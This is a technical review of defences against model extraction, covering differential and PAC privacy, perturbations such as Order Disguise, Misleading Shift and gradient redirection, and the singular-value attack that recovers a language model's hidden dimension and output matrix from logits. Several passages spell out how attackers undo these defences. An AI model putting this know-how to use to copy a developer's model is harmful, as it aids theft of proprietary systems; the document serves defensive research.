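Private prediction avoids the worst-case calculation for a model that exposes only its outputs. In *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) point out that DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the gradients at every training step, whereas users of a commercial model see only its output. Their system, which builds on the earlier PMixED, splits the private data into separate parts and fine-tunes one model on each. To produce the next token, it mixes each model's prediction with that of a public model, averages the results and samples from the average. Each record can influence only one of the fine-tuned models, so its effect on the average is small.

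Every answer then adds to the total privacy loss. With PMixED, the developer has to decide in advance how many predictions to allow. The newer system measures the privacy loss of each prediction as it is made, and Flemings and colleagues report almost 100,000 predictions at a total $\varepsilon$ of about 5.25, though this figure itself depends on the private data. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) avoids open-ended privacy loss by using private records to generate synthetic examples. Each token generated adds to the loss, but the finished examples can be put in prompts any number of times without adding more, because later use is post-processing.

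It is hard to see how a developer could use such ensembles to release activations. A server can average the predictions of several models because they share a vocabulary, but coordinate 17 in one network generally means something different from coordinate 17 in another network trained separately. Even if all the models started from the same base, their average activation would describe a network that doesn't exist, and a researcher would learn about the deployed model only indirectly.

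Two papers from 2026 reduce the cost per answer by using a different definition, probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, introduced it. The developer specifies how likely each possible secret is and what would count as a successful attack. The system is PAC private if no attacker can succeed with more than a chosen probability, even one who knows this distribution and has unlimited computing power. The proof goes through mutual information. If $p_0$ is the best chance of success before seeing any answers, $p$ the chance afterwards, and $S$ now stands for the secret, then

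$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \le I(S; \text{answers}).$$

The developer can run the system on many possible secrets, measure how much the answers vary, and add noise to match. The developer doesn't need to know the largest possible change.

Zhu and colleagues apply this to classifiers, with the choice of training records as the secret. They allow each answer to leak at most $2^{-32}$ units of information. Over a million answers this adds up to 0.00023, which limits membership inference to a success rate of 51.08%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the service was still 87.79% accurate. The researchers then used 210,000 of these private answers to label public images, and trained a new model on them. This model reached 91.86% accuracy. Anyone can query it without limit, and membership inference will still succeed at most 50.49% of the time.

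Zhu and colleagues present this new model as a way to publish a classifier safely, and it does protect the training records. But the procedure is also distillation, and a customer who sent in the same public images and kept the answers could do much the same. The customer's copy would perhaps be less accurate, since Zhu and colleagues also filter out labels that are likely to be wrong. Their copy was more accurate than the noisy answers it learned from, at a level of record privacy where an attacker can barely do better than chance. This is stronger evidence for the second view than Tramèr and colleagues' useless algorithm, because here the model is worth copying.

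Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extend the method to text in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, and their design shows why the noise doesn't block capabilities. They form 128 overlapping subsets of a private corpus, with each record in exactly half of them, and fine-tune a small add-on to GPT-2 on each subset. The secret is which subset is the real one. All 128 versions vote on every token. When they disagree, the server adds noise according to how much they disagree. When they agree, the server adds none, because the vote can't reveal which subset is real.

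In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's experiments, the versions all agreed at most positions. They agree on whatever doesn't depend on having seen a particular record, which includes most of what makes the model useful. The system kept at least 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning, with membership inference limited to 51.08% after a million tokens. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani list model extraction as a separate threat and warn that "inference privacy is not content protection". At a budget where nobody could tell whether the real version had memorized a planted string, the system still produced that string at essentially the same rate.

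### A guarantee for the weights themselves

Tramèr and colleagues suggested applying differential privacy to the model's parameters, so that no query lets an attacker distinguish closely neighbouring models. They left open how this would work. Written out, the condition is that for any two neighbouring models $W$ and $W'$, and any set $S$ of possible answers from the server $A$,

$$\Pr[A(W) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(W') \in S] + \delta.$$

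This definition has the same form as ordinary differential privacy but no longer refers to the training data. It is hard to decide which models count as neighbours, because models have no natural unit of difference like the single record in a dataset. Distance between weights is a poor choice, since reordering a network's hidden neurons changes many weights without changing its behaviour.

Suppose, then, that two models are neighbours if their activations differ by 1%. For a vector of length 64 this is a distance of 0.64. Let the server add fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every coordinate, which makes the noise as strong as the signal. An attacker who wants to know which of the two models is running can compute, for each token, the direction in which their activations differ. The attacker measures each noisy answer along that direction and adds up the results. With $k$ tokens,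 and $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, even the best test is wrong with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.64\sqrt{k}}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The attacker is wrong 37% of the time after one token and 0.07% of the time after 100 tokens, about a paragraph of text. To keep the attacker wrong 40% of the time, the server would need noise of about 13 per coordinate for 100 tokens and about 1,260 for a million. The figures here and in the next paragraph are this report's own calculations and assume the same difference at every token.

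Hiding a 1% difference would achieve little, because the attacker could still learn the model to within about 1%, which would be an excellent copy. To hide differences of 50%, the developer needs noise of about 630 for just 100 tokens, which is nearly as bad as the worst case for records.

One objection is that these calculations assume far too strong an attacker, who already has both candidate models and only needs to choose between them. A real attacker has to find billions of unknown numbers. Xiao and Devadas make this objection to differential privacy in general. If only the average of a dataset is published, nobody can reconstruct the dataset from it, even though anyone can use it to tell apart two datasets with different averages. Their definition of privacy works for any secret, so a developer could treat the weights as the secret and choose the noise according to how hard it makes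 reconstructing them.

This does require far less noise. Suppose the server for the 8-billion-weight model in the previous section releases a million activation vectors of the kind above. Under the ceiling given there, noise of about 1.4 per coordinate keeps the total leak to 1% of the model's 128 billion bits. If every setting of the weights was equally likely to begin with, the PAC privacy inequality then limits the chance of recovering every weight exactly to about 1% (own calculation). The second view is therefore right that a guarantee about records doesn't protect the weights, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that noise never can.

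But 1% of the bits is still 1.28 billion, enough to write out four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. To give a single such matrix the same assurance over a million answers, the developer would need noise of about 33 per coordinate (own calculation). That much noise is sufficient but may not be necessary, because real attacks won't extract every bit that the noise lets through. The assumption about the attacker's starting point, however, favors the developer, because someone who has an earlier open model from the same company may begin with a good guess at many of the weights.

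Noise can give little protection when the attacker may ask many questions. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, considered a secret list of $n$ bits, one per person, and a server that reports approximately how many people in any chosen group have a 1. If each answer is off by at most $E$, the attacker can ask about every possible group and then find a list that fits all the answers to within $E$. For the group of people who have a 1 in the true list and a 0 in the attacker's, the true count is the group's size and the attacker's count is 0. Both counts are within $E$ of the server's answer, so the group has at most $2E$ members. The same bound holds for people who have a 0 in the true list and a 1 in the attacker's, so the attacker gets at most $4E$ bits wrong.

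Asking about every group takes an exponential number of queries, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that roughly $n\log^2 n$ random groups are enough for an efficient algorithm to recover almost the whole list if the errors are small compared with $\sqrt{n}$. The true counts for random groups themselves vary on the order of $\sqrt{n}$, so preventing this recovery takes errors about as large as the differences an honest user wants to see. This holds whether the noise is fresh or consistent, because the argument uses only the size of the errors. A neural network is more complicated than a count, but before the nonlinearity, each coordinate in a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so an attacker who knows those inputs can recover weights by regression.

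Calibrating noise to the average case also becomes harder as the secret grows. Attackers can choose each question based on earlier answers, so Zhu and colleagues' server tracks how likely each possible secret now looks to the attacker. This is feasible for 128 possible subsets, but not for every possible setting of 8 billion weights. The developer can instead use a fixed noise level that works for any sequence of questions, as in the calculation with 1.4, but then it can't add less noise where the answers are stable.

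Where protecting only the weights lets a developer add less noise, it leaves the model's capabilities less protected. If nearly every plausible set of weights for a good model gives the same answer to a question about software security, the answer reveals almost nothing about which weights the developer has. A server that calibrates its noise to protect the weights would therefore release that answer almost unchanged, and a competitor could train on it.

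## The view that noise must be designed against copying

The third view is that a developer should start from the copier's training procedure and choose errors that the procedure will learn along with the model. A competitor who trains on a model's answers doesn't care how strongly they depend on one training record or one weight. The competitor needs the errors to disappear during training, and independent errors mostly do.

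Wang and colleagues turn this into a statistical framework that they call model privacy. The developer owns a function $f^*$. The attacker sends $n$ queries $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and the server returns

$$\tilde Y_i = f^*(X_i) + e_i,$$

where a defence mechanism $M$ computes the errors $e_i$ from the queries. The attacker chooses a query strategy $Q$ (which inputs to send) and a learning algorithm $T$ (how to turn the answers into a copy $\hat f_n$). Honest users bear the utility loss, which for squared error is

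$$u_n(M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(f^*(X_i) - \tilde Y_i\right)^2\right].$$

The developer gains a privacy level of

$$\mathrm{PL}_n(M) = \inf_{Q,T}\; \sup_{f^*}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat f_n - f^* \rVert^2.$$

This is the copy's error when the attacker uses the best method available and $f^*$ is the hardest function of its class to copy. A server that returned pure noise would have a high privacy level but be useless to its customers, so Wang and colleagues compare defences only at equal utility loss, written $U$ below.

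If the privacy level equals $U$, the copy is about as wrong as the service. A good defence should make the copy more wrong than the service, and random errors usually don't. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) analyses a classifier that flips a coin for every input in a region containing a share $2\varepsilon$ of the queries ($\varepsilon$ is not a privacy budget here). Half of those answers are wrong, so the service is right $1-\varepsilon$ of the time. The attacker can't tell the true model from one with the opposite labels throughout the region, and a copy made by guessing between them has an expected agreement with the true model of $1-\varepsilon$, the same as the service. BDPL comes close to this case, and its copies agreed with the original about as often as the defended service did.

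Where the errors fall can make the copy more or less accurate than the service. In one simulation by Xian and colleagues, wrong answers fell evenly on both sides of the decision boundary and largely cancelled, so the copy was right 92% of the time and the service only 86%. In another, with different queries and a different perturbation, most of the wrong answers gave the rarer label, and the copy was right 90% of the time and the service 98%.

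### Errors that survive averaging

Independent noise only delays an attacker copying a linear function. For more general functions, Wang and colleagues assume only the smoothness condition $|f^*(x) - f^*(x')| \le C\lVert x-x'\rVert^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A nearest-neighbour copier predicts the value at a new input by averaging the answers to the closest queries. The table gives the copy's squared error up to constant factors, with an example for two inputs, $\alpha = 1$, $U = 0.25$ and 10,000 answers (own calculation, with all constants set to 1).

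| Noise on the answers | Copy's squared error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $n^{-2\alpha/d}$ | 0.0001 |
| Independent | $(U/n)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ | 0.005 |
| Long-range correlated, $\gamma = 0.1$ | $(U/n)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)} + U n^{-\gamma}$ | 0.10 |
| The same constant on every answer | $U$ | 0.25 |

In long-range correlated noise, the correlation between two errors $k$ places apart falls off only as $k^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Adding up the correlations over all pairs gives the average of $n$ errors a variance of about

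$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{(1-\gamma)(2-\gamma)}\,n^{-\gamma},$$

instead of $\sigma^2/n$. For $\gamma = 0.1$, the average of 10,000 errors still has 68% of the original standard deviation, compared with 1% for independent errors. Once the $n^{-\gamma}$ term dominates, halving the copy's squared error takes about a thousand times as many answers. In the two-input example with independent noise it takes four times as many (own calculation). The rate holds for nearest-neighbour copiers and for every other learning algorithm.

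This protection is weaker than it sounds if the attacker sends inputs in random order, because the part of the noise that survives averaging is again close to a common offset. The copy's outputs are then all wrong by roughly the same amount, and one true value from any other source is enough to correct them. A constant added to all of a language model's logits needs no correction, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

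The developer can distort the shape as well by correlating the errors of neighbouring inputs instead of consecutive ones. For one input variable and evenly spaced queries, the copy's error then falls as $n^{-2\alpha\gamma/(2\alpha+\gamma)}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, halving the error takes 5.7 times as many answers instead of four (own calculation). But Wang and colleagues point out that the developer needs all the queries in advance to do this. If the server has to answer each query immediately, it can only correlate errors in the order the queries arrive, and the attacker controls that order.

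The correlated term also matters less as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs and $\alpha = 1$, the copy's error under independent noise falls only as $n^{-0.02}$, so correlation slows the copier further only if $\gamma$ is below 0.02 (own calculation). Copying would be impossible at that rate, but large models can be copied in practice because they have far more structure than smoothness alone, which these rates don't account for.

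Wang and colleagues also prove that, under any defence, a nearest-neighbour copy's error is at most of the order of $U$, unless $U$ is so small that the copier would make larger errors even with clean answers. This is because a copier who returns the answer to the closest earlier query repeats that answer's error and adds only the error caused by the difference between the two inputs. The developer can make the copy much worse than the service only if the copier uses a different learning algorithm with a weakness to exploit.

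### Order Disguise

Order Disguise is Wang and colleagues' defence against polynomial regression. Here $f^*$ is a polynomial of degree $p$ in one variable. The attacker doesn't know $p$, so they fit polynomials of every degree up to some maximum and keep the one with the best trade-off between close fit and few terms. The developer picks a target degree $k$ above $p$ and tries to make the attacker choose it:

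1. The server collects all $n$ queries and builds a matrix $\Phi$ with one row $(1, X_i, X_i^2, \dots, X_i^k)$ per query.
2. It computes $e_1$, the vector of the values $X_i^k$. An error of this form grows quickly for large inputs.
3. It computes $e_2 = \Phi(\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi)^{-1}u$, where $u = (0,\dots,0,1)$. Up to scale, this is the part of $X^k$ that no polynomial of lower degree can reproduce on these queries, so the attacker can fit it only by going up to degree $k$.
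4. It scales $e_1$ and $e_2$ to length 1, adds them, and rescales the sum to length $\sqrt{nU}$, which makes the mean squared error exactly $U$.
5. It adds the result to the true answers.

Suppose $f^*(x) = (2x-1)^2$, the queries are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the target degree is 3, and $U = 0.01$, which is a typical error of 0.1. The true answers are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, and the server returns 0.95, 0.35, 0.02, 0.21 and 1.19. These five values lie exactly on a cubic. An attacker who fits that cubic gets 6.5 at $x = 1.5$, where the true value is 4, so the copy's error there is 25 times the typical error in the answers. Fitting a quadratic instead gives 4.4 (own calculation).

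The copy does worst on inputs larger than any the attacker sent, and the theorem relies on this effect. It assumes that inputs large enough to dominate the average error are so rare that the attacker's sample almost certainly contains none. For normally distributed queries, the developer can set $k$ to about $4\ln n$, which makes the copy's error at least on the order of $k^2 U$. The ratio of the copy's error to the utility loss therefore grows without limit as the attacker sends more queries, whereas with independent noise it falls as $1/n$.

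Wang and colleagues simulated this with the same quadratic function and 20 to 500 queries. They set $U$ at 0.25, which makes the errors about as strong as the signal. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy. Independent noise helped little, and correlated noise helped more, but less than a constant. Order Disguise was the only defence for which the copy's error exceeded the utility loss.

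Their defence for regressions with many variables works on similar lines. Some attackers use methods such as LASSO, which keep only the variables that seem to matter. The server picks variables that don't affect $f^*$, works out the closest imitation of the true answers that they allow, and moves its answers towards that imitation. In a simulation with 40 variables, of which 15 mattered, and 50 queries, this produced the worst copies of any defence tested and led the attacker to select the most wrong variables. (A defence for logits that gives a language model a false hidden dimension also misleads the attacker about the size of what they are trying to recover.)

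The nearest-neighbour limit shows how much these defences depend on the attacker's method. A quadratic on a bounded interval is smooth, so an attacker who switches from polynomials to nearest neighbours gets a copy with an error of at most the order of $U$, whatever the server does. Order Disguise causes a larger error only while the attacker keeps using the answers to choose a polynomial's degree.

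### A test on a language-model classifier

Order Disguise works on polynomials, so Wang and colleagues used a different defence, Misleading Shift, for a test on language models. They defended a hate-speech detector built on a language model and trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The detector returns the probability that a comment is toxic. The attacker sent it 1,000 to 5,000 comments and trained a small network on top of a ready-made model that turns sentences into vectors.

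With no defence, an attacker could make a copy with 85% accuracy from 1,000 answers. At one cent per answer, that costs \$10, while paying people to label the original training data at the same rate would cost over \$1,000. An attacker who used comments from a different collection needed about \$50. Shuffling the probabilities at random hardly slowed the copying, and neither did an older defence that makes confident answers less confident. Another older defence had a limited effect by replacing uncertain answers with those of a deliberately bad model.

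Misleading Shift finds the class that the detector predicts most often in the user's batch of queries, adds a constant $\delta$ to the logarithm of that class's probability in every answer, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If most comments in the batch are normal and $\delta = 2$, an 80% probability that a comment is toxic becomes 35% (own calculation). Copies trained on these answers classified nearly every comment as normal. Their F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches with the share of flagged comments that are toxic, was close to zero. At every level of utility loss, this defence harmed the copies far more than the other defences did.

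An attacker who knew about the defence could probably undo it, because the shift preserves the order of the comments from least to most toxic. With $\delta = 2$, the attacker only has to lower the threshold for calling a comment toxic from 50% to about 12%, and a small set of labelled comments would show that the threshold needs lowering. The attacker could also send each comment twice, once among mostly normal comments and once among mostly toxic ones. The first answer lowers the log-odds of "toxic" by $\delta$ and the second raises them by $\delta$, so their average is the true value (own calculation, assuming the same $\delta$ for both batches).

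### Bending the student's gradient

Researchers had designed noise against copying for some years before this theory existed. They worked on image classifiers that return a probability for each class, and targeted the training of the copy (the "student") directly. Let $y$ be the vector of probabilities the server returns for a query, and let row $j$ of the matrix $G$ be the gradient of the student's log-probability for class $j$ with respect to the student's weights. One step of ordinary training then moves the weights in the direction

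$$G^{\mathsf T}y = \sum_j y_j\,\nabla_\theta \log p_j.$$

The answer $y$ determines how much each class's gradient contributes to the step, so the server can change the step's direction by changing $y$ slightly.

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) chooses the answer $\tilde y$ whose training step makes the largest angle with the step the true answer $y$ would produce, subject to a limit on $\lVert \tilde y - y\rVert_1$. The server doesn't have the student, so it computes the gradients on a stand-in network with random weights. For each query, it considers every answer that puts all the probability on one class, finds the one that turns the step furthest, and mixes as much of it into the true answer as the limit allows.

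In one of the attacks Orekondy and colleagues tested, which used 50,000 queries, the targeted perturbation reduced the accuracy of a copied digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8% and lowered the service's own accuracy by less than one percentage point. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's fell by 2 points. Differentially private training and random noise degraded the service heavily when used to push the copy's accuracy below 70% (they report figures of 39% and 56.4%), while the targeted perturbation lowered the service's accuracy by about 1%.

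The perturbation slows the student more than it misdirects it. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation limit of about 1 let the service keep most of its accuracy but turned the student's average step by only 24.9 degrees, even when the service knew the student's exact weights. A step turned by that angle still has about 91% of its length in the honest direction (own calculation). At the maximum limit of 2, the average step turned by 115 degrees and the student got worse as it trained, but answers perturbed that much are also useless to customers.

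Perturbations of this kind can also cancel each other, because the server chooses each one separately. Gradient redirection, from Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, pushes every step towards the same target direction $z$ in the space of the student's weights, so the pushes add up. This is a form of correlated noise, with the correlation in the effects on training. The server maximizes $\langle G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y, z\rangle$ under the same kind of limit. It gives each class a score, the corresponding entry of $Gz$, and moves as much probability as it may from the lowest-scoring classes to the highest-scoring one. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this is the best possible answer, and their method needs only about three extra runs of the stand-in network per query, whereas computing $G$ in full takes one for every class. (Antidistillation methods later adapted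 this approach to language-model text.)

They report results at equal harm to users, and these depend a lot on how harm is measured. Without a defence, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong on 9% of test images. When the service was allowed to lose one point of accuracy, redirection raised the copy's error to 16.4%, prediction poisoning to 12.6% and random noise to 9.8%. When the limit was instead on the average change to the probabilities, redirection raised the error to only 9.5% at a limit of 0.1, and to 15.5% at 0.5, which means moving a quarter of the probability between classes in a typical answer.

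Targeting helped much less on the bird classifier. At a change of 0.5, when the attacker used unrelated photographs, the copy's error was 58.3% with redirection and 57.1% with random noise, compared with about 41% without a defence. When the photographs resembled the training data, the error was 55.6% with redirection and 50.7% with random noise, compared with about 40% without a defence.

### What the developer must know, and how attackers adapt

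These defences need good information about the attacker. Order Disguise needs the learning algorithm and the complete set of queries. Most of Wang and colleagues' theorems assume that attackers and honest users draw their inputs from the same distribution and send them all at once. Wang and colleagues leave the case where attackers choose each query after seeing earlier answers as an open problem. Mazeika and colleagues got their best results by training the stand-in on the attacker's queries, which they assumed for simplicity arrive in one batch, but they acknowledge that a developer may not know it is under attack.

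Attackers can respond by keeping only the most likely class from each answer and discarding the probabilities. Orekondy and colleagues found that this defeats any version of their defence that never changes the top class, and that copies recover up to all of their original accuracy. When the server could change the top class, the copy was still 9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. Redirection also remained effective against this countermeasure in most of Mazeika and colleagues' tests, but it then protects the model partly by giving honest users wrong labels.

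A more general response for the attacker is to reconstruct the true answers before training on them. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, include this step in their model of the attacker. An attacker could run the same defence on a model they own, where both the true and the perturbed answers are visible, and train a network to recover the true answers from the perturbed ones. Tang and colleagues report that earlier perturbation defences don't stop the latest adaptive attacks, and that their own defence resists them considerably better, with less loss of usefulness for users.

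Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reviewed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences and found that attackers can fool many of the defences, while others work only under specific conditions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) still describe existing defences as not very effective against attackers who generate their own query data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write that current theory can't establish how extractable a model fundamentally is.

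The attacker has an advantage because the server must fix the error in each answer when it sends it, while the attacker can store the answers and try other learning algorithms for years, using a small set of trusted labels to see which copy works best. A designed perturbation would therefore be safe only if it misled every method the attacker might try later.

### Researchers who train on the answers

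Orekondy and colleagues justify their defence by arguing that attackers train a model on the answers and honest users don't. This fairly describes users who want a photograph classified, but an honest researcher who fits a probe to activations is also training a model on what they receive.

Suppose a researcher wants to find how a model represents truth. A simple probe takes the average activation over true statements and subtracts the average over false ones. If the server adds an error $e(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$, the researcher's estimate becomes

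$$w' = w + \mathbb{E}[e(x) \mid \text{true}] - \mathbb{E}[e(x) \mid \text{false}],$$

where $w$ is the correct direction. Independent noise averages out of the last two terms, and a constant error cancels between them. Neither does the researcher lasting harm, and neither does much to stop a copier. An error that harms a copier for longer has to vary with the prompt in some way that the copy will learn. It is then likely to be related to some of the properties that researchers look for.

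Even a small error can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the activations have length 64 and the two class averages differ by a vector of length 4. The server adds an error of length 6.4, a tenth of the activation's length, along one direction at right angles to $w$. The error has a positive sign for 75% of the true statements and 25% of the false ones, and a negative sign for the rest. The average errors for true and false statements then differ by 6.4, so the researcher's estimate is 58 degrees away from the correct direction, and more prompts don't improve it (own calculation). A test on new statements wouldn't expose the mistake if the server perturbs those activations by the same rule, because the wrong direction does predict truth in the released data.

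Wang and colleagues' utility loss doesn't measure this kind of harm, because it counts the error in each answer separately. For a researcher who fits something to the answers, the appropriate measure is the error of the fit, which Wang and colleagues already use to measure the harm to a copier. The two fits differ in that a copier learns to predict activations from prompts, while a probe predicts a property of the prompt from its activation. If the developer knew which property a researcher was studying, it could keep the perturbation unrelated to that property, or out of the directions that carry it. To avoid those directions, though, it would have to know them in advance, and they are often what the researcher is trying to find.

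## Recovering weights from noisy or rounded logits

The most direct evidence on whether noise protects a language model's weights concerns the last layer. For each prompt, the network computes a final activation vector with $h$ coordinates and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$, which gives one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The hidden dimension $h$ is usually much smaller than $l$. Meta's open model Llama-7B, for example, has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

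Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of $W$. It has $l$ coordinates, but it can vary in only $h$ directions. If an attacker collects the logit vectors for $n$ prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$, then

$$Q = WH,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the final activations, which the attacker doesn't see. The rank of $Q$, meaning the number of its columns that aren't combinations of the others, can't exceed $h$. After slightly more than $h$ prompts, each new logit vector is a combination of earlier ones.

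The attacker can see this in the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its columns extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. With exact arithmetic, $h$ of them would be positive and the rest zero. On a real computer the rest are tiny but not zero, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows this for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. The number of sizeable singular values grew with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048.

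The same calculation gives the output matrix. The singular value decomposition writes $Q$ as $U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ holds the perpendicular directions, $\Sigma$ their strengths and $V$ the matching combinations of prompts. If the attacker keeps only the $h$ sizeable singular values, then

$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = WR,$$

where $R$ is an unknown matrix of size $h \times h$. The attacker thus has $W$ up to a linear transformation. Logits alone can't reveal $W$ exactly, because a transformer with a different output matrix and suitably altered inner layers would return the same logits for every prompt.

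Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and, for five of them, found the hidden dimension to within one. With the best choice of $R$, the root-mean-square error of the extracted matrix was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix. The sixth model, GPT-2 Small, has 768 dimensions but appeared to have 757, because numerical error at the default precision hid its weakest directions. Running the model in 64-bit arithmetic revealed them. Rounding can therefore hide part of a model from this attack, but here it hid only the directions that affect the logits least.

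### The attack on OpenAI's models

No commercial service returned full logit vectors at the time, but some interfaces let users work them out indirectly. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole output matrix of its ada model for about \$4 and babbage's for about \$12. OpenAI confirmed the models' hidden dimensions, 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, for \$200 and \$800, and estimated that extracting the matrices would cost \$2,000 and \$8,000. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish those dimensions.

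The attack no longer works in that form. It relied on the log-probabilities that the service returned and on logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Google changed its interface first and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the project page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI's change stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities that users see. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025).

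If a developer gives researchers full logits, an easier version of the attack becomes possible again. Carlini and colleagues treat full access as a toy case and build their attacks on restricted interfaces from it. With full logits, attacking a model with 4,096 dimensions takes only slightly more than 4,096 prompts, while a researcher might make a million requests. A query limit strict enough to stop the attack would also stop most research, so a developer that wants to release logits and hide the last layer has to change the logits.

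### How much noise hides a direction

To test Gaussian noise that stays the same for each prompt, Carlini and colleagues added simulated noise to logits they had already recovered and repeated the extraction. After scaling every matrix to a norm of 1, they compared the GPT-2 result with the true matrix, and the ada and babbage results with their own noise-free extractions.

The error in the recovered weights grew with the noise. Carlini and colleagues plot noise scales from 0.0001 to 1 against errors on an axis marked from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$. GPT-2's output matrix has about 39 million entries, so at a norm of 1 a typical entry is $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$. An error of $10^{-7}$ is then 0.06% of a typical entry, which makes the copy of the layer nearly perfect, while an error of $10^{-4}$ is 62%, which makes it poor (own calculation, taking the norm to be the square root of the sum of all squared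 entries).

They call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't measure the harm to users or how much an attacker gains from sending more prompts, both of which a developer would need to know. The harm is large at the upper end of the noise range. With noise of 1 on every logit, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is typically wrong by a factor of about four (own calculation).

Random-matrix theory gives an estimate of that gain. Suppose the server adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every logit, independently for each token and each prompt. Let $a$ be the root-mean-square size of the logit vectors along one of the $h$ directions. Without noise, that direction's singular value in $Q$ is about $a\sqrt n$. The noise alone produces singular values up to about $\sigma(\sqrt l + \sqrt n)$.

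Weyl's inequality states that adding a noise matrix changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the noise. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* to analyse when the attack still works, and point out that it guarantees little against independent noise in high dimensions. It guarantees a visible gap in the singular values only if $a\sqrt n$ is more than twice the largest singular value of the noise. If $\sigma$ is at least $a/2$, this condition is never met, however many prompts the attacker sends (own calculation).

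But this is a worst case, in which all the noise works against the attacker. Independent noise spreads over all directions about equally, and a standard result on weak signals in large random matrices gives the point at which a direction stands out from it:

$$\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2} > \sqrt{\frac{l}{n}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > l\left(\frac{\sigma}{a}\right)^4.$$

For a vocabulary of 32,000 and $\sigma = a$, the direction becomes detectable after about 32,000 prompts. For $\sigma = 2a$ it takes about 512,000, because doubling the noise multiplies the number of prompts by 16. (These figures and those in the next three paragraphs are own calculations. They treat each direction separately, which is accurate only if $h$ is small compared with both $l$ and $n$.)

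Just above the threshold, an attacker can detect that a direction exists but can barely estimate which direction it is. For $\sigma = a$, estimating it to within about 6 degrees takes 6.4 million prompts. Noise too weak to hide the hidden dimension can therefore still make the entries of $W$ hard to recover.

Still, $\sigma = a$ is a lot of noise, because $a$ measures a component spread over all 32,000 logits. If all 4,096 directions were equally strong, a typical logit would be only $0.36a$ in size, so the noise would be nearly three times as large as the logits. Noise a tenth as large as the logits would hardly delay the attacker. In a real model some directions are much weaker than others, and noise hides those first. The attacker then somewhat underestimates the hidden dimension and misses the parts of $W$ that matter least.

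The threshold doesn't depend on whether the noise is fresh or consistent, as long as different prompts get independent draws. Fresh noise is still worse for the developer, because an attacker can repeat prompts and average the answers. With $\sigma = 2a$, sending 32,000 prompts four times each halves the noise, so 128,000 queries achieve what would take 512,000 without repeats. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose defence *Caliber* adds Gaussian noise to logits, prove that for a single prompt no method does better than such averaging in the worst case. They add that the proof doesn't limit extraction, where an attacker combines answers to many prompts. Computing singular values combines answers in this way, because all the prompts share the same $h$ directions.

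### Rounding the weights and rounding the logits

Many developers store weights at low precision to save memory, and Carlini and colleagues tested whether this adds enough noise to stop the attack. They compared Llama-7B at 16 bits with versions quantized to 8 and 4 bits. The attack recovered the same hidden dimension from all three with the same number of queries, and the singular values didn't differ meaningfully. They find this unsurprising because quantization to 8 or 4 bits generally doesn't change a model's performance much.

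Another, more basic reason is that they rounded the weights, not the released logits. Rounding the weights changes the model once, before anyone queries it. The rounded model still multiplies $h$ coordinates by a fixed matrix, so its logits still vary in only $h$ directions, and the attacker recovers the matrix in use. Carlini and colleagues suggest that quantized weights could help an attacker, because infinitely many matrices $WR$ fit the logits but only one should have every entry at a permitted quantization level. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, though perhaps not in every case.

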